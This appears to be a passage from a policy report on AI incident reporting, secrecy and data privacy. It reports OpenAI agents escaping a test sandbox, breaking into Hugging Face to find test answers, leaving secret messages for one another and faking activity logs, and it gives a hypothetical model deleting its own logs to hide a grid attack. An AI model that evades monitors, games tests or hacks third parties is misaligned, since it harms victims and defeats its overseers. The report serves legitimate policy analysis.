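A dispute in October 2026 raised many of these questions. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting initiative, took part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Its staff tried for several days to get into Anthropic's systems and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral gained access to meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal Slack messages.

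Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems. The intrusion did not affect source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by failing to disclose everything it had done, and of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security.

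Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which drew on The Washington Post's account. In a draft report that the Post reviewed, Cathedral argued that the episode exposed a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, read the report at the newspaper's invitation and judged that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

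The press accounts mention no lawsuit. If Anthropic sued, much would depend on which rule Cathedral had broken. If the rules excluded outside suppliers' software, Cathedral's entry was itself unauthorised. If the rules allowed the entry and Cathedral then reported too little, a hacking claim would be weaker under *Van Buren*, because the breach would concern what Cathedral did after entering. Korean reporters say Anthropic describes the access as unauthorised 서 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] 앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출..."개보위에 정보 유출 신고*. A supplier might also have its own claim, since Anthropic can permit tests only of systems it controls.

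The story reached the press, but Anthropic obtained written confirmation that Cathedral had deleted the data and would not use it again. Cathedral can still describe what its agents reached, though it presumably no longer has the records that would show whether it or Anthropic is right about how serious the breach was.

The data exposed in the test included details of about 100 corporate accounts in South Korea, and 서 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] 앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고…'72시간 의무' 위반 논란* reported that the country's privacy commission opened a formal investigation of Anthropic on 10 November. Anthropic had notified the commission 21 days after it learned of the intrusion, although Korean law generally allows 72 hours. A company that faces regulatory penalties has another reason to set strict limits on what outside testers may access.

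OpenAI responded to the episode by inviting Cathedral to work with OpenAI's staff and models to test the company's defences, according to KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité*. OpenAI also more than quadrupled its average bounties for all but minor flaws. With OpenAI's permission, Cathedral can attempt the same kind of break-in with little risk of a hacking claim, but what it may publish about the results will depend on its agreement with OpenAI.

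## Incident reports that governments hold in confidence

Some of the worst failures happen in models that outside testers cannot access, so governments have begun to require developers to report these failures. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. Officials keep the reports largely secret.

### One report under California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers four kinds of event:

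- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

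A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

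Suppose that on 1 March a developer discovers that a model it uses internally has been deleting entries from its own activity log to hide its attempts to break into a power grid's control system. Nobody has been hurt, so only the category on deception can apply. That category probably applies, because the model hid its conduct from the company's monitors and an attack on a power grid could kill more than 50 people.

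The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident, until 16 March, to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Both deadlines run from discovery, so a company that monitors its models badly may never discover an incident it would have to report.

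The report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The developer does not have to attach logs, identify the cause or explain which safeguards failed. It may send an amended report if it learns more, but it has no duty to.

The office or the state attorney general may, but need not, pass the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The act does not provide for sending the report to the grid's operator or to other developers whose models might behave the same way.

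A journalist who requests the report under the California Public Records Act has no right to it, because SB 53 exempts it. The state constitution required the Legislature to justify that exemption. The Legislature found that reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not mention trade secrets or the value of candour. The safety justification is strong in the weeks after the grid attack, when someone might copy the method, but weaker a year after the company has fixed the flaw. The exemption has no end date.

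A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and the Legislature cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill. Smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report but face no penalty under that clause.

California might one day receive no incident reports, because its Office of Emergency Services may let developers comply with an equivalent federal standard instead, even if that standard doesn't require them to report to the state.

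From 1 January 2027 the office must also produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the Legislature as the recipient. The grid attack would probably appear as one incident in a total. Few companies train models of this size, so the office could hardly give more detail without revealing which one was responsible.

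Large frontier developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The secrecy is stricter than for incident reports, because only staff with a specific need to know may see these documents, and the clause that lets officials share incident reports with the governor or the federal government does not mention the summaries.

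### Redactions in published safety documents

SB 53 also requires developers to publish some documents. Large frontier developers must post a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must post a transparency report when they release a new model, and large ones must include summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

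The developer may redact these documents as far as necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Nobody has to check a developer's redactions, and the developer does not send the state an unredacted copy, though the attorney general could presumably demand one in an investigation. SB 53 does not define "trade secret", so a company can start from the broad reading, which covers even a failed test result.

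The main restraint is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that omitted the alarming half of a result and published the rest might violate that ban, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A vague but accurate statement would be harder to challenge. For example, wording like Anthropic's public statement that AI had sped up its research by less than double would probably withstand a challenge.

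### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Arnold and Llerena (2026) of LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. Except in emergencies, New York has the shortest reporting deadline of the frontier-model regimes in the table below. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, so outside auditors will examine how these companies handle incidents.

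The EU's AI Act creates two duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay", and a voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that only the providers of these systems have duties under Article 73. The Commission gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73 but later proposed postponing most of the rules on high-risk systems.

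| Regime | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality rule | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in emergencies, a suitable authority | Exempt from public-records requests | Anonymised totals each year from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Follows California's model | The office's annual report |
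| EU, Article 55 and the Code of Practice | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Article 78 | Nothing routinely |
| EU, Article 73 | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruption of infrastructure | Market surveillance authority of the country concerned | Article 78 | Nothing routinely |

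The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The invented attack on the power grid failed, so it would not obviously count. The Code of Practice is wider because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which have a five-day reporting deadline.

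Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that they receive under the act, except in the cases covered by Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include disclosures that reveal wrongdoing. People can also request documents from the Commission under the EU's general access rules. The Commission may refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A journalist can therefore at least argue that the danger to the public outweighs the company's interest, an argument that SB 53's blanket exemption does not provide for.

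Under the Commission's guidance, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which notifying a regulator does not automatically lead to a penalty, but cautions that the principle has yet to be proved in practice.

### What became public about Hugging Face

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 tested both the Californian and the European rules. To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI ran them as agents without some of the safeguards in its public products. They ran in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. On 8 July agents escaped through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July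 they broke into its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report that OpenAI later published.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion into the company's systems driven "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the company. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

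For the next week, Hugging Face, the victim, remained the better source. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page account with OpenAI's short list. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, but it could see only what they did on its side. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with the security company CrowdStrike on the technical facts and with METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, on the models' behaviour.

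OpenAI's technical report then revealed the warnings that came before the attack. Agents had been leaving one another messages in Artifactory since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the system offline and fixed several weaknesses, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the agents escaped again. A report containing only the four items California requires could have omitted all of this.

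METR and Redwood Research published an independent report in late August, but on terms OpenAI had set. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that they also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. The public therefore knows a good deal about what the agents did but much less about who at OpenAI knew what, and when.

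### Which laws required a report

California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require the hack to be reported. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

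That reading is plausible but open to argument. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so only the category on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena break it into three elements:

- The models had to use deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they might have been using any available means without trying to hide it.
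- They had to do so outside a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, so this element is arguably met.
- Their conduct had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy, because the incident caused limited financial harm and was far removed from mass injury.

Snow's statement and the LawAI article both predate METR's report, which found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence makes deception much easier to show, but it does not settle whether the risk of catastrophe rose materially. A developer has to make that judgement about itself before it files anything.

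Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has opened an investigation into the hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The public cannot check, because the incident reports are exempt from disclosure and the first annual report is not yet due.

On 31 July, European officials said that OpenAI had told the Commission about the incident before going public, and that Anthropic had done the same with similar intrusions it had just disclosed, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also formally notified the AI Office under the AI Act.

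Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required the Hugging Face incident to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's commentary for the think tank cep, concludes that the incident probably fell outside the act, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The model chiefly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

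However, Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official has argued that the act can apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which cites Euronews. The argument makes practical sense because the attack hit another company's live servers. The text supports it less well, because OpenAI did not choose to test its model in the real world and Article 55 concerns models that are on the market. The Commission would have a firmer basis if GPT-5.6 Sol, a second model in the attack, was already on the market at the time.

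OpenAI's notification did not satisfy the Commission. By October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for detailed information about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The office has not announced any breach or penalty, published the requests, or said whether they are formal decisions, which carry more legal force.

### The RubyGems attack

OpenAI made no such notification about an earlier attack on RubyGems, a public library from which programmers download code written in Ruby. On 11 May 2026 AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to the library, and its operators stopped accepting new accounts while they dealt with the packages. A member of RubyGems' security team announced the attack the next day. Nobody outside OpenAI publicly connected it to the company for four months.

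On 11 September, three researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, published evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. Many packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and the agents retrieved files with the same tricks used on the German wiki. According to the researchers, the agents had run their own code on a related site's servers and tried to steal users' credentials through an unknown vulnerability. It is unclear whether they succeeded.

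OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems but said they did so for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws (Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*). A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

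Euractiv's headline presents this as a breach of EU rules, but the article acknowledges that the act is unclear about how serious an incident has to be. By OpenAI's account, there was no serious harm and so nothing to report. The researchers describe an attempted theft of credentials, which might fall under the Code's provision on cybersecurity breaches if an attempt counts. The agents were also in training or testing at the time, which raises the same dispute over Article 2(8). In California, the case for a duty to report is weaker than for Hugging Face, because the packages show no obvious deception of OpenAI.

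The researchers said that OpenAI had not told RubyGems of its responsibility either. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, wrote that either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face incident, or it knew and chose not to contact the victim. Reporting laws handle both cases badly, because no deadline applies until a company discovers an incident, and a company that knows of one can decide that it falls below the reporting threshold without disclosing that decision.

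The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the hijacked German wiki but would not say when, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the standard is "without undue delay" and the agents had been active in the spring. Euractiv later stated that OpenAI had not reported the incident at all. Outsiders cannot look up the filing to settle the conflict.

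The secrecy rules explain only a small part of what stayed hidden in these cases. The narrow definitions mattered more because they let OpenAI treat some incidents as not reportable. The Hugging Face, RubyGems and wiki incidents became public through victims, outside researchers or OpenAI's announcements, not through government reports.

### Does secrecy buy candour?

The best evidence that confidentiality encourages people to report comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

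The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

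Denmark offers a rough before-and-after comparison. Air traffic controllers there used to risk punishment and publicity if they reported their own errors. In 2001 a new law made reporting compulsory, confidential and largely free of punishment. The air traffic control service received more than 900 reports of all kinds in the first year. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, presumably mostly because controllers were more willing to report, not because flying had become more dangerous. Confidentiality can't explain the whole increase, because the law also made reporting compulsory.

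Companies can similarly argue that if an AI developer expects its report to reach newspapers and plaintiffs, its lawyers will include only what the law requires.

But the comparison with aviation supports California's rules less than it seems to, because NASA's scheme protects individuals who volunteer their own mistakes, while SB 53 protects companies that have a legal duty to report. Confidentiality could still encourage a company to write more, but the state asks for only four items, so it gives up publicity in return for very little detail. The exemption from public-records requests also does not by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding a copy from the company in a lawsuit, which is the use of a candid report that lawyers fear most.

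Aviation also publishes far more. NASA puts the anonymised reports themselves into a public database. When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes a report that names the airline, the aircraft and its manufacturer. Federal law encourages cooperation by barring the use of the board's report as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which limits what people may do with the information instead of who may read it.

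Keeping incident reports confidential can hide serious risks, as it did with medical devices in the United States. The US Food and Drug Administration runs a public database where doctors can look up device failures by product and manufacturer. For years it also let some manufacturers send summaries of well-known problems to a separate, non-public database. In 2019 Kaiser Health News reported that the second database had received at least 1.1 million reports since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the non-public one held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who relied on the public figures would have badly underestimated the risk. The agency closed the programme and released the data later that year.

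Publishing incident reports also need not stop companies from filing them when the law requires it. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required makers and operators of automated cars to report certain crashes, and it publishes the data with the companies' names. Companies may ask it to withhold confidential details, and for years Tesla kept its descriptions of crashes from being published, but anyone could still see which company's car had crashed, when and roughly where.

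For AI incidents, the arguments for secrecy and for disclosure mostly concern different information. The need for secrecy is strongest for methods (the exploit, the prompts and the layout of a company's defences), while the public has the strongest claim to know that an incident happened, which company and model were involved, what kind of harm it was and whether the problem is fixed. A hospital choosing an AI agent needs these facts about the incident and has little use for the methods, but California withholds both.

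Public discussion can also improve an investigation. Arnold and Llerena credit academics, critics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors with asking many of the important questions about the Hugging Face incident, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether there had been earlier signs. OpenAI later answered some of them in its technical report. If the only record had been a confidential report to California, few of those people would have known to ask them.

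### Proposed changes to incident reporting

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count events that "could have caused harm" as incidents, including near misses like the one that preceded the TWA crash. They also treat a reporting system's goal as one of seven design choices, along with others such as who files reports and whether the reporter stays anonymous. A system can leave out names if it is meant to help engineers learn, but not if it is meant to hold companies to account.

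Arnold and Llerena focus more on widening what developers must report than on making reports public. They would require developers to report loss of control, deception and model theft even if nobody is hurt. Developers would also have to report unexpected events, advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. These duties would cover models that a company uses only internally. Regulators would need the power to refine the rules as the technology changes and to demand more information after an incident. Under such rules, OpenAI would clearly have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, and probably the RubyGems attack too.

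To keep the burden reasonable, they would allow later deadlines for non-urgent incidents, with a brief notice first and a full report once the company has contained the problem. They also warn that if a developer has to report only what its risk assessments find, it has a reason to carry out fewer of them, so the law should set minimum standards for assessments.

They want clear promises that trade secrets will stay confidential, because companies will otherwise resist a broader duty. But they also want state agencies to share reports with governors, legislatures and the federal government, and they criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of assessments of internal use. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. They add that governments should be able, where appropriate, to warn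 the public and companies exposed to the same flaw, which is the kind of warning that United never gave TWA.

In August 2026 OpenAI called for a narrower change, asking California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face intrusion fits that definition. By OpenAI's account the RubyGems incident does not, since the company maintains that the agents retrieved public information, and neither does the German wiki incident. As quoted, the proposal would require developers to monitor for serious incidents but would not by itself require anyone to report them.

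State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required annual outside audits, which might have uncovered incidents that a developer missed or chose not to report.

Auditors do not solve the secrecy problem unless somebody outside the company can read their full findings. One remedy is to require auditors to send the state an unredacted report while the public gets a redacted one, much as Transluce gives its full report to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The state could then judge whether the redactions were justified, which nobody does under SB 53 today. Readers would still have to rely on officials, but officials do not profit from the model under review.

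California can address some of this without new legislation. SB 53 requires the reporting mechanism to "include" the four items, so the Office of Emergency Services could arguably ask for more, at least on a voluntary basis. By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but this duty does not cover the definition of an incident. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, stresses that California's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois have already copied California's definition of an incident, including its gaps.

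Congress has its own proposals, including the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and a bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, but neither is law. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

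## Personal data, sealed court files and defamation

The log of a failure in an internal test mostly concerns the AI system and its developer, but when the system fails a member of the public, the log is that person's conversation. It may contain their medical history, their quarrels and the names of people who never used the system. Readers often need these details to judge the failure, because they cannot tell whether a chatbot answered a suicidal teenager badly without knowing what the teenager wrote. Withholding such a log protects both the user and the developer, and outsiders cannot tell which reason matters more to the developer.

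### Who may release a conversation

The rules depend on who holds the log and where.

| Holder | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Usually needs the user's consent, unless the log is truly anonymous | Unsettled; the company's own privacy promises may bind it more than statute does |
| User | Free to publish their own details; other people's need a legal ground | Generally free to publish, with some risk of a claim by others named |
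| Bereaved family | Depends on national law | Generally free to publish what it finds; the company may refuse the rest |
| Reporter | Journalism exemption, which varies by country | Strong protection for truthful reports on public matters |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person. Anyone who publishes it needs a legal ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. The rules are stricter for data on health, sex life, religion and politics, all of which people discuss with chatbots. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the regulation protects people and not companies, a developer cannot use it to hide its own conduct, but the developer can object that a log identifies users or staff.

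Users can demand a copy of their data and publish what concerns only themselves, but a conversation about a partner's illness also contains the partner's data. The GDPR exempts purely household activity, but the EU's Court of Justice has long held that the exemption doesn't cover posts on the open internet. In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under an earlier law, a Swedish church volunteer had broken the rules by mentioning a colleague's injured foot on her website.

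Article 85 requires each member state to exempt journalism from many of these rules where that is necessary to protect free expression. People who are not professional journalists can also be covered. In *Buivids* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a man who filmed officers in a Latvian police station and posted the video on YouTube might qualify if his sole purpose was to inform the public. National rules differ widely. Sweden gives its constitutional press freedom priority over the GDPR, while Britain, which kept the regulation after leaving the EU, requires the publisher to have reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest. A reporter with a leaked conversation can therefore often publish it, but may have to justify each identifying detail.

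The GDPR does not protect dead people's data, and national laws fill the gap in different ways. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered Facebook to give the parents of a 15-year-old girl access to her account. A train had killed her, and they wanted to know whether she had taken her own life. The court reasoned that her contract with Facebook passed to her heirs, as letters and diaries do. The heirs of a chatbot user could make the same argument.

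In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer communication or storage services to the public from revealing the contents of customers' messages. They may reveal them with the consent of the sender or recipient, or to the authorities in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The act has no exception for civil subpoenas, so Apple could not get a website's emails from the site's provider.

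How the act applies to chatbots is unsettled. An email provider carries messages between other people, but a chatbot company is arguably the recipient of what the user types. If so, the company could itself consent to the release. The act also covers companies that process data for customers, but only if they have no authority to read the contents for other purposes. A developer that trains models on its users' conversations might not meet that condition.

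The act does not stop users from publishing their own conversations. The highest court in Massachusetts held in *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017) that the administrators of a dead user's estate can consent to disclosure on the user's behalf. Their consent permits the company to release the messages but does not compel it to, and many state laws require the company to hand over contents only if the user had agreed.

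Families can often get the conversations from the person's phone. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his father found the conversations with ChatGPT on his son's phone. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* shows that the family gave reporters portions of the transcripts. Victims who never held the account are in a weaker position. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself after telling ChatGPT about his suspicions of her. Her estate sued OpenAI that December and said the company had refused to hand over the full conversations.

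Few privacy statutes restrict American reporters. They can be liable for publicising private facts, but generally only if publication would be highly offensive and the facts are of no legitimate public concern. For example, a chatbot's dangerous advice is plainly of public concern, but the medical diagnosis of a friend the user mentioned probably is not.

### Why removing names may not be enough

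In August 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 customers for research, with numbers in place of names. Within days, reporters at The New York Times traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, using her searches about her town and people with her surname. AOL withdrew the file, but others had already copied it. A long chatbot conversation usually reveals more than a list of searches, because people explain their circumstances.

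Under the GDPR, data is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Replacing names with numbers is normally not enough. In 2025 the Court of Justice accepted that the same file can be personal data for a company that holds the key linking numbers to names and anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to trace anyone. This helps a researcher who receives logs under strict conditions, but it helps much less with publication, because the readers may include the user's classmates or former spouse. If a news story quotes one line of a conversation, anyone can also search a published collection for that line and read the rest.

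### Discovery and the 20 million ChatGPT logs

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over logs that it would never release voluntarily. In discovery, the stage before an American trial when the parties exchange evidence, each side can demand material that is relevant and proportionate to the case. But a judge can issue a protective order that limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a newspaper from publishing what it had learned through discovery in a case against it. The newspaper could still print the same facts if it got them from another source.

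The largest such dispute over AI logs arose when The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The publishers first asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, about 0.5% of those it had kept. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' works (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a full conversation reveals far more than a single exchange, just as hearing a whole private discussion reveals more than hearing a five-second snippet.

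Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. Wang considered even unrelated conversations relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers' work. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but thought the reduced sample size, the removal of identifying details and the protective order protected them well enough. He also contrasted ChatGPT users, who had chosen to send their words to OpenAI, with people whose phones had been tapped.

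The AOL episode suggests that removing identifying details would give weak protection on its own. The protective order matters more because it lets the publishers' lawyers and experts study the logs but not publish them. The users, who were not parties to the case, have to trust those lawyers.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it could search its data for their work (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied breaking a preservation order or misrepresenting its search abilities. The sanctions could bar it from relying on the 20 million conversations (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The publishers were also waiting for Stein to rule on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes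 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### When a court may seal a filing

Evidence that the parties exchange in discovery is usually private, but a strong presumption of public access applies once a party uses it to ask a judge to decide the case. In the federal courts that cover New York, a judge who seals such a filing must make specific findings that secrecy is needed to protect a higher value, and must seal no more than necessary. Privacy or a genuine trade secret can justify sealing.

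California's state courts apply a similar test. The judge must find an overriding interest that outweighs public access, a substantial probability that openness would harm that interest, and no less restrictive way to protect it. The parties' agreement to keep a document secret is not enough. The test does not generally apply to papers filed in discovery disputes, so a log filed only in such a dispute is easier to keep from the public.

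In September 2026, newly unsealed filings made public part of the evidence in the copyright case. In one exchange, an OpenAI researcher told Greg Brockman, the company's president, about a "hack" to get round The New York Times' paywall, and Brockman replied "ah nice", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’*. The underlying documents remained sealed or redacted at the companies' request, so readers saw only the quotations the publishers had chosen, not the full emails. The disclosures concerned executives, who have a weaker claim to privacy over what they say at work than users have over their conversations.

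### Adam Raine's conversations

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. According to the public defender Eliza Orlins in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, and that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

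Both counts could be right. Their meaning depends on the order of the messages and on what ChatGPT wrote between the warnings, and the public can check neither. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI accused the family of quoting the conversations selectively and filed the logs under seal to supply the missing context. OpenAI said it had limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly, but its public account included Adam's statements to ChatGPT about his mental health since the age of 11, and his claim that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. Acquaintances can easily identify those people, who cannot point to the full log to defend themselves.

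OpenAI denies wrongdoing and was still contesting the case in November 2026. More families have chosen to publicise such conversations. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, filed three further suits in October and put material on each complaint online. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, brought one of these suits and have described how his exchanges with ChatGPT changed over three months, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

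### California's suit against OpenAI

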